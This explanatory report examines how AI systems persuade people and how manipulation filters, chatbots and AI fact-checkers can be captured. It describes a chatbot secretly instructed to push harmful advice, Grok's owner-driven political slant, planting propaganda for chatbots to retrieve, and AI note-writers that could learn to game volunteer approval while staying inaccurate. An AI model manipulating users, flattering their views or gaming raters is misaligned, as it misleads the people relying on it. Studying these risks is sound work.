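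The legal scholar Daphne Keller has asked who would pay for these services. Each service would also have to check much of the same material as the others, and might need access to posts that a user's friends had shared privately. Another problem is that people who prefer agreement can pick a filter that shows them views they already hold.

Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues have shown that a ranking service can work without the platform's help. Before the 2024 election, they gave 1,256 X users a browser extension that used a language model to identify posts hostile to the other party or to democratic norms. Moving these posts down the feed for about ten days made people feel warmer towards the other party by about two points on a 100-point scale. The researchers chose the ranking rule, so the experiment doesn't show what users would choose.

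### Tools that detect manipulation

Researchers have also begun to build filters aimed at manipulation itself. *Proactive Defense* (Volkova, Dupree and colleagues, 2025) presents BRIES, a design with four parts: one writes manipulative text, another identifies the techniques in it, a third rewrites the text to remove its fallacies, and the last measures the results. The researchers took their test texts from an existing synthetic dataset and did not use the first part.

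Detection was measured with F1, which combines the share of a technique's uses that the software finds with the share of its alarms that are right. A perfect score is 1. GPT-4 scored above 0.90 on most of the 23 techniques, including appeals to fear. But several models scored below 0.20 on red herrings, attempts to shut down a conversation, and attacks on someone's reputation. Small changes in the instructions also affected scores. Mistral 7B scored 0.26 on appeals to authority, 0.90 when it also had to state its confidence, and 0.04 when given a description of each technique.

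Volkova and colleagues judged the rewritten texts with software that scores features such as sadness and moral language. No people took part, so the results do not show whether a reader would be harder to persuade. The results also do not include a separate rate of false alarms on honest articles.

By contrast, *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* tested its DISARM interface on 488 Americans, who asked a chatbot for advice on a subject such as managing money. The chatbot had secret instructions to push them towards something harmful, such as high-risk financial decisions. About half of the participants saw an ordinary chat window. The others saw a notice after the third reply that the chatbot could be manipulative. Tags under its replies then named the kind of pressure it was using, and clicking on a reply highlighted the manipulative phrase and explained the tactic and its possible goal.

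People with the ordinary chat window moved 15.3 points on a 100-point scale towards the belief the chatbot was promoting. People with DISARM moved 3.3 points, or 78% less. They also rated the chatbot as less ethical and less reliable, but their intention to follow its advice fell less than those ratings. About 40% of their messages raised no objection and fewer than 5% challenged the chatbot's motives, so labels can apparently help people who don't argue back.

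However, the labels were unusually good because the chatbot planned each tactic before writing its reply, and DISARM had access to that plan. An independent filter would have only the reply. The researchers tried labeling 100 replies from the text alone and measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Two of the researchers agreed only moderately, at 0.35 to 0.49. A language model agreed with them at 0.01 to 0.11, little better than chance, and they gave up on it. The experiment shows how much a nearly perfect detector could help, but nobody has yet built one that works from the text alone. An AI company might come closer by monitoring its own model's reasoning.

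Part of the effect may also come from the opening notice, which the DISARM study did not test separately. Orchinik and Rand's single paragraph of warning cut persuasion by about half without any detector. The DISARM study did not include an honest chatbot, so it could not measure how often wrong labels would lead people to reject good advice. It warns that such an interface could become a "protective honeypot", which reassures people that it is safe to keep talking to a manipulative system.

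### When a better filter makes people less careful

Spam filters can create the same false reassurance. Graham noticed that a very good filter makes each false alarm more dangerous, because its users stop checking the spam folder. *Content Filtering with Inattentive Information Consumers* (Ball, Bono and colleagues, 2024) analyses what happens when people also stop examining the messages that get through.

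In their model, a filter blocks some messages and forwards the rest. The user can examine a forwarded message, at a cost in attention, before accepting or ignoring it. Let b be the benefit of accepting an honest message, c₁ the loss from missing one, c₂ the loss from accepting a manipulative one, and λ the cost of attention. The user's best policy depends on q, the share of forwarded messages that are manipulative, and on two thresholds:

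q_H = (e^(b/λ) − e^(−c₁/λ)) / (e^(b/λ) − e^(−(c₁+c₂)/λ))

q_L = q_H × e^(−c₂/λ)

If q is below q_L, the user accepts everything because checking isn't worth the effort. If q is above q_H, the user ignores everything. In between, the user checks messages, but imperfectly.

For example, if b and c₁ are 1, c₂ is 4 and λ is 2, the thresholds are about 9% and 67%. The table applies the model to a case with 100 honest messages and a good filter that blocks 80% of manipulative messages and 2% of honest ones.

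| Situation | Manipulative messages sent | Forwarded to the user | Accepted by the user | Honest messages accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, user checks | 25 | 25 | 9 | 92 |
| Good filter, if the user kept checking as well as before | 25 | 5 | 2 | 90 |
| Good filter, user stops checking | 25 | 5 | 5 | 98 |
| Attacker adjusts to a poor filter | 10 | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| Attacker adjusts to the good filter | 48 | 10 | 10 | 98 |

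In the first three rows, the attacker sends a fixed number of messages. The good filter reduces the share of manipulative messages below 9%, so the user stops checking and accepts five manipulative messages instead of two. The user loses some of the protection but saves the effort of checking, and is still better off than without the filter. Ball and colleagues prove that improving the filter never makes the user worse off if the attacker is fixed and the filter counts the user's effort as a loss. But an improvement may not help until the filter is accurate enough. If two-thirds of the forwarded messages were still manipulative, the user would go on ignoring them all.

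The last two rows describe an attacker who anticipates the user's response. This attacker sends as many messages as possible without making it worthwhile for the user to check, which keeps q at 9%. If the attacker sent more, the user would start checking and accept fewer. In the fourth row, the filter is so inaccurate that its operator does better to forward everything. After the operator installs the good filter, the attacker sends almost five times as many messages, and the user accepts just as many manipulative ones as before. The better filter leaves the user slightly worse off, because the user also loses two honest messages.

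This result depends on messages costing the attacker almost nothing. Graham hoped that filters would put spammers out of business by reducing replies per email. That works if sending five times as many emails costs more than the extra replies earn. The model's assumption is more accurate for an AI persuader that can write and send messages very cheaply.

An operator can also have the wrong priorities. If it competes on detection rates and disregards its users' time, it may forward doubtful messages for them to check. Ball and colleagues show that this can leave everyone worse off until the filter is accurate enough that the operator prefers to block those messages.

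Ball and colleagues assumed that users know how accurate the filter is and respond rationally, and they did not test the model on people. Gordon Pennycook and colleagues did find a similar reaction in experiments published in 2020. When they put warnings on some false headlines, people judged the false headlines without warnings to be slightly more accurate, apparently because they took a missing warning to mean that someone had checked the headline. The effect disappeared when the researchers also marked some true headlines as verified. A filter that shows which messages it has checked may therefore give people less reason to trust the rest.

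## How institutional and AI filters can be captured

A filter is captured when it comes to serve someone other than the people who rely on it. People who trust a filter stop checking what it lets through, so whoever controls it can reach them when they are least careful. Advertisers can pay to get past it, its owner can change its rules, and outsiders can plant material for it to pick up. An AI filter can also add a slant that nobody asked for. Capture is hard to notice because a captured filter may still do most of its job well.

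### Customers who pay to get through

The best-documented case of capture through payment is in ad blocking. In 2011 eyeo, the company behind Adblock Plus, started Acceptable Ads, a programme that lets through advertisements that meet certain rules, such as never covering a page's content. Users see these advertisements unless they opt out.

According to Adblock Plus, only companies that gain more than 10 million extra ad views a month have to pay. If 5% of a site's visitors block ads, the site would need about 200 million ad views a month to reach that threshold. The Next Web (2015) put the fee at 30% of the extra revenue, and Fortune (2016) reported that Google and Amazon were paying.

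Adblock Plus denies that advertisers can pay to bypass its rules, saying that every advertisement must meet them whether or not anyone pays. But eyeo earns more when more advertisements qualify, which gives it a reason to keep the rules loose. *Measuring the Impact and Perception of Acceptable Advertisements* found that the list of exceptions grew from 9 entries in 2011 to more than 5,900 in spring 2015, and that it affected 59% of the 5,000 most popular websites. The list also allowed advertisements on 2.6 million parked domains, which are registered web addresses with no real site. The programme had 250 million monthly users by 2022, according to eyeo's *Acceptable Ads reaches quarter billion users*.

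Whether this is capture depends on why someone installed the blocker. The rules limit how intrusive an advertisement can be, but do little about how misleading or persuasive it is. Users still get tidier pages, but those who wanted fewer sales pitches see some of them again. They can turn these ads off by unticking a box, as AdBlock's *Acceptable Ads FAQ* explains, and researchers can inspect the list. An AI assistant that took money to favour some messages might not leave such a list.

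### Owners who change the answers

Grok, a chatbot owned by Elon Musk's company xAI, answers questions on Musk's social network, X. Users often treat it as a filter, replying to a doubtful post with "@grok is this true?". Its answers depend partly on its system prompt, standing instructions that xAI writes and can change at any time.

In February 2025, Grok briefly blocked results saying that Elon Musk and Donald Trump spread misinformation. Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, reports that an xAI co-founder blamed an employee for changing the prompt without approval. If that account is right, one person could change what a widely used chatbot told all its users.

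xAI changed the prompt again that July, after Musk had criticised Grok for "parroting legacy media". Fortune (2025) reported that users saw its answers shift to the right. In one, Grok called electing more Democrats "detrimental" and cited the conservative Heritage Foundation.

The *New York Times* then tested whether the prompts were responsible. Reporters gave Grok 41 political questions from a University of Chicago survey organisation, using the different system prompts xAI had used over time, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*. FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025) quotes results showing that by 11 July, answers to more than half the questions had moved to the right, especially on government and the economy. About a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion.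 An owner can therefore shift a chatbot's politics quickly by changing its system prompt, but can't control the shift precisely.

Grok 4, released the same month, sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before answering a contested question, although its system prompt had no instruction to do so. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* reports the programmer Simon Willison's explanation that the model probably had information that xAI had built it and that Musk owned xAI. xAI responded with an instruction for the model to give its "own reasoned perspective" (Willison, 2025). The slant may have been accidental, and reading the original prompt would not have revealed it.

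Governments can also pressure owners. In 2017 companies took down two chatbots in China, Microsoft's XiaoBing and Turing Robot's BabyQ, and modified them to stop them criticising the Communist Party.

None of these cases shows how much users' opinions changed. In the eight-week experiment by Velez and colleagues, a chatbot's passing remarks had very little effect. But someone who asks Grok whether a post is true is likely to pay attention to the answer.

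### Outsiders who write for machines

Chatbots that search the web can repeat what they find there, which gives outsiders a reason to publish for chatbots instead of people. The best-known suspect is the Pravda network, about 150 websites that republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. A page in the AI Incident Database cites an estimate that the network published 3.6 million articles in 2024. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports a warning from the American Sunlight Project, a research group, that the sites seemed designed to influence chatbots rather than human readers. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) documents links to the sites in Wikipedia and Community Notes, so material planted in one filter can spread to others.

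Auditors disagree about how well this works. NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported in March 2025 that leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33% of answers. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* criticised NewsGuard for using obscure questions and for counting some answers that had flagged a claim as disinformation. The paper's own test put 13 questions repeatedly to four chatbots. The think tank Demos tested five models on claims from a fake human rights group under EU and US sanctions (Nilsson-Julien, 2026, *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet*). The Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) focused on subjects with little or no mainstream coverage. For *LLM grooming, measured* (2026), Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies asked four AI assistants in three languages about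 Latvia's parliamentary election.

| Audit | Answers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *LLMs grooming or data voids?* | 416 | 5% supported a false claim, 8% cited the Pravda network |
| Demos, reported by Nilsson-Julien | Not stated | 16.6% served the propaganda, 52% rejected it |
| Global Disinformation Index | 128 from each of two models | About 70% repeated false or contested claims |
| Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues | 18,263 | Cited sources tied to hostile states in 34.6% of Russian, 9.8% of English and 4.0% of Latvian answers |

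Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of questions. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, nearly all the citations of the Pravda network came in reply to very specific questions on which reputable sources had published little. If a chatbot repeats propaganda in 70% of its answers to such questions and 1% of its other answers, and one question in 1,000 is of this kind, its overall rate is only about 1.1%. An auditor who asks only these obscure questions would also be correct to report 70%.

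A propagandist can create such a gap by inventing an event, because no newspaper covers something that didn't happen. But somebody has to ask about the event, so the propagandist still needs people's attention. The Latvian result is more worrying because ordinary questions about an election led assistants to cite these sources, especially when people asked in Russian. Assistants can cite a source without endorsing it, though, and the citations did not increase before the election. The summary of the Latvian report attributes the differences mainly to how assistants retrieve sources.

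The most recent evidence is more reassuring. Greene and Shapiro (2026), in *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?*, report that leading chatbots repeat and cite Kremlin propaganda much less often than earlier work suggested. When the chatbots do present it, they question it more than half the time. Greene and Shapiro say earlier audits used too few questions and models. Some of the models Demos tested were also small or old, and OpenAI said it had already retired the OpenAI model that Demos used.

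Outsiders can also have commercial motives. Companies now sell "generative engine optimisation", which means shaping online content so that chatbots pick it up. Carl Miller, a co-founder of Demos's social media research unit, warns that hostile states could easily use the same methods, though he does not accuse these companies of working for one.

### AI that writes the corrections

X admitted the first AI writer to Community Notes in September 2025. Volunteers still rate the notes, and the public sees a note only if people who usually disagree support it, but AI soon took over much of the writing. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* counted 24 AI accounts that wrote 7.4% of all notes between that September and the following March. According to Indicator's *8 AI bots now write 50% of X's Community Notes*, eight AI accounts wrote 50.3% of the visible notes in the first three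 weeks of May 2026. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), who work for SpaceXAI, report in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* that a single system, the Community Writer, wrote 52% of the visible notes in June. SpaceXAI runs both the Community Writer and Community Notes.

AI writers have eased the shortage of notes. The number of notes reaching the public each day rose by 86% in about a year. In June, 42% of the posts with a visible note had no note proposed by a human.

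Volunteers also seem to like AI notes. In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran their own AI writer for three months and compared 1,614 of its notes with 1,332 human notes on the same set of posts. Raters across the left, centre and right rated the AI notes higher on average, though the advantage was smallest on the right. The AI notes cited more reliable sources and used more neutral language. The AI writer's main weakness was correcting jokes and opinions that needed no correction. Raters called the note unnecessary in 36.6% of critical ratings of AI notes, compared with 25.7% for human notes.

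The Community Writer works in four steps:

1. One model predicts which posts are likely to earn a note that the public will see.
2. Two versions of Grok research the post and draft notes. One of them has had extra training on what volunteers found helpful in the past.
3. Other models discard drafts that volunteers would probably reject.
4. After a note goes up for rating, the software checks the ratings every minute and deletes the note if it seems likely to fail, sometimes after only three ratings.

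Every step is meant to win the volunteers' approval, which X's rules also reward. An AI writer's hit rate is the share of its notes that succeed minus the share that volunteers reject. A writer with a hit rate of 10% may submit 50 notes a day, and one with 20% may submit 500.

Approval is a good target only as long as volunteers can tell when a note is wrong. In their proposal *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, Li, De and colleagues (2025), some of them X staff, warned that AI could learn "helpfulness hacking", or writing notes that sound neutral and well sourced but are inaccurate. Barnes had similarly forecast that companies would train automated corrections to be effective and end up training them to persuade. There is no sign yet that this has happened on X, but the three evaluations of AI notes measured ratings and sources, and none had experts check whether the notes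 were true. In critical ratings, volunteers called AI notes incorrect about as often as human ones (24.0% and 22.6% of those ratings).

A writer can also introduce a slant by choosing which posts to write notes on. Suppose each of two parties publishes 100 misleading posts, and an AI writes accurate notes on 60 from one party and 30 from the other. Volunteers approve every note because each one is fair, yet readers see one party corrected twice as often. The scoring system cannot detect this because it scores each note separately. Human writers could fill the gap if enough of them keep writing. R Street Institute warns that a few anonymous operators could add a consistent bias. Outsiders can at least look for this slant in the Community Writer, because SpaceXAI has published its code and posts reach it partly through users' requests.

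### When one model persuades and filters

On X, Grok already answers users who ask whether a post is true, drafts notes about posts, and helps decide which drafts go to volunteers. In the sample studied by Li and Bakker, 2.6% of the notes written by humans cited a Grok answer as a source. If Grok is wrong, several of these checks can repeat the mistake and appear to confirm one another.

Li and colleagues also suggested having AI systems debate a note's merits to help volunteers rate it. The debate might expose errors that a busy volunteer would miss. But it would bring AI into the step that still depends on human judgment, and a debater from the same model family as the AI that wrote the note might miss the same errors.

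The same overlap could arise in shopping. Someone might talk to a seller's Sponsored Agent in ChatGPT and then ask ChatGPT whether the offer is good. OpenAI supplies both, and would have a financial reason to make ChatGPT's answer favor the seller.

No one has documented an AI filter deliberately letting through persuasion by its own model family, so for now this is a forecast. Such persuasion could get through without any collusion, because a model that rates an argument as convincing when writing it will probably rate it the same way when checking it.

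### Barnes's trusted assistant

Barnes imagined capture by an assistant that has earned its user's trust. It correctly answers everyday questions that the user can check, and sounds wise about the rest. The user comes to rely on it more than on friends for questions they can't check, and lets it decide what they read, for example through a personal news summary. By then, to leave, they would have to give up a product that organises much of their life.

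The assistant in this scenario could reinforce its users' beliefs even if its owner isn't malicious. Barnes expects companies to train assistants on users' reactions, and users to reward strong arguments for what they already believe and weak versions of opposing arguments. The assistant would then learn to supply both. Since it also chooses the news, users would rarely see a good opposing argument that might make them suspicious.

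Parts of this scenario already exist, including sycophantic chatbots and people who get news from them. But most people in the Reuters Institute's survey neither trusted chatbots' answers nor used them weekly for news, so few are close to the full scenario. Barnes rated the threat from AI persuasion as perhaps a tenth as large as the threat from AI systems that pursue their own goals, and called the numbers behind these forecasts very made-up. One reader thought Barnes had overlooked a more mundane danger, that AI lets one censor do the work of hundreds and makes ordinary propaganda about twice as effective.

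### Wei Dai's question to Paul Christiano

Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of AI models on human feedback, wrote a story about a future in which AI temporarily protects people from AI persuasion. Wei Dai asked how people in that future would avoid adversarial content without retreating into an "info bubble" with trusted AIs and humans and blocking everyone else.

Christiano replied that there was no short answer. He expected people to ignore strangers' messages, as many already do, and to have automated systems read most messages first and explain what each was meant to achieve. Senders would put down deposits or accept legal liability, so they would lose money if a message proved harmful. He compared the problem to computer security and thought it could be solved in principle, but might be too hard for civilisation to cope with.

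His main argument was that recognising manipulation takes about as much skill as producing it. If an attacker's AI can predict that a message will lead someone into a mistake, an equally capable defender can predict it too and warn that person.

Dai objected that an attacker could imitate an ordinary conversation about morality while steering it towards a chosen conclusion. A filter might compare each message with what the sender would normally say, but then it would also flag honest people who had changed their minds. Moral progress would depend on the filters' predictions of what people would say. If the filters were wrong, people might be unable to work together to fix them, since every proposed correction could look like another attack.

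Christiano preferred to judge a message by its effect on the reader. Suppose that messages in an honest conversation push the reader towards some conclusion half the time and away from it half the time. An attacker drafts a dozen messages at each turn and sends the one that pushes hardest towards the conclusion. Ten messages in a row will then almost certainly push towards it, which would happen by chance in about 1 in 1,000 honest conversations. A defender can spot this pattern without knowing anything about the sender.

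The weakness, which Christiano acknowledged, is that good arguments can also push consistently in one direction. If the conclusion is right, ten honest remarks may all support it. Only the attacker knows which drafts it threw away. Christiano thought this mattered mainly when the answer depends on something that other people know but the listener and their AI don't. He also suggested postponing difficult moral debates until AI development had settled down, but worried that people would keep arguing online and tell their AIs not to interfere.

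His reply makes isolation unnecessary only for people whose filter is as capable as the attacker's AI and serves their interests. An assistant captured by its owner could be just as capable and still not warn the user.

### Remedies and the routes they leave open

Competition between filters mainly limits capture by owners and paying customers. If one assistant slants its answers, users can compare it with another and switch. This works less well against outsiders, because rival assistants search the same web. All five models in the Demos audit cited the sanctioned group favourably at least once. Competition also fails when the rival products run on the same underlying model, or when users prefer whichever filter agrees with them.

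Outside auditors can in principle find capture by any route, but only if they ask the right questions often enough. If an owner slants one answer in 1,000, an audit of 416 answers has about a one-in-three chance of including a slanted one. Greene and Shapiro therefore built software to test chatbots at scale. Answers that depend on a user's history are harder to audit, since an auditor's account may never receive them. Auditors also find capture only after it has begun, and somebody still has to make the company act.

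Publishing a filter's rules makes it harder for owners to change them quietly or make secret deals with customers. Researchers could measure Acceptable Ads because the list of exceptions was public, and the *New York Times* could test Grok because it had the old prompts. But publication also helps outsiders design material that gets through. And published rules show little about what a model learned in training, such as Grok 4's tendency to look up its owner's opinions.

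A legal duty to the user would go further. The law professor Jack Balkin has proposed treating some online companies as "information fiduciaries", which would owe loyalty to their users much as lawyers owe loyalty to their clients. An assistant's maker would then break the law if it took money to mislead users or slanted answers to benefit the owner. The legal scholars Lina Khan and David Pozen object that company directors already owe loyalty to shareholders, whose interests may conflict with users'. The duty also would not stop outsiders from deceiving an assistant whose maker follows it, or prevent a slant that nobody intended.

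Christiano's deposits are meant to deter outsiders. In the earlier example, a message costs a hundredth of a cent and succeeds once in 100,000 attempts, so each success costs $10. If senders must deposit ten cents per message, and a filter catches one manipulative message in ten and keeps the deposit, each success costs about $1,010. Even a mediocre detector would then make many mass campaigns too expensive. But whoever ran the scheme would decide which messages counted as manipulative, and could keep opponents' deposits on honest ones. Deposits are also hard to apply to web pages that a chatbot finds itself.

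### What the EU AI Act forbids

The European Union's AI Act bans some manipulation outright. Article 5 covers AI systems that use "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness or purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". The ban applies when three further conditions are met:

- The technique materially distorts people's behaviour, or aims to, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
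- It leads them to take a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
- The decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

A separate clause bans exploiting people's age, disability, or social or economic situation in harmful ways. Both bans have applied since 2 February 2025. Companies that break them risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

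The ban could apply to owners, customers and outsiders who use AI to cause serious harm, such as a fraudster with a persuasive chatbot. It probably doesn't cover most of the capture described here. A chatbot that steers someone to a sponsored $10 book does no significant harm. A one-sided list of true facts may not count as deceptive, and a small political slant spread over millions of answers may not harm any identifiable person. According to the Act's introductory text, common and lawful advertising practices are not in themselves harmful manipulation.

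The transparency duties are in Article 50, which took effect on 2 August 2026. Companies must design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. Makers of generative AI must mark its output in a form that software can detect. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed giving systems already on the market more time to comply with this marking rule. Users of the technology must disclose deepfakes. They must also disclose AI-written text published to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a human has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

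Under these duties, people learn that an AI is speaking but not who wrote its instructions, who paid for a recommendation or where its information came from. In the experiments by Gallegos and colleagues and by Chen and colleagues, knowing that a message came from an AI did not make it less persuasive. A rule requiring assistants to disclose sponsors and changes to political instructions would more directly address the influence of owners and customers. Enforcing it would give governments more influence over assistants, which is also a risk. In one of Barnes's scenarios, Western governments require assistants to pass on official guidance about elections and about which sources to trust.
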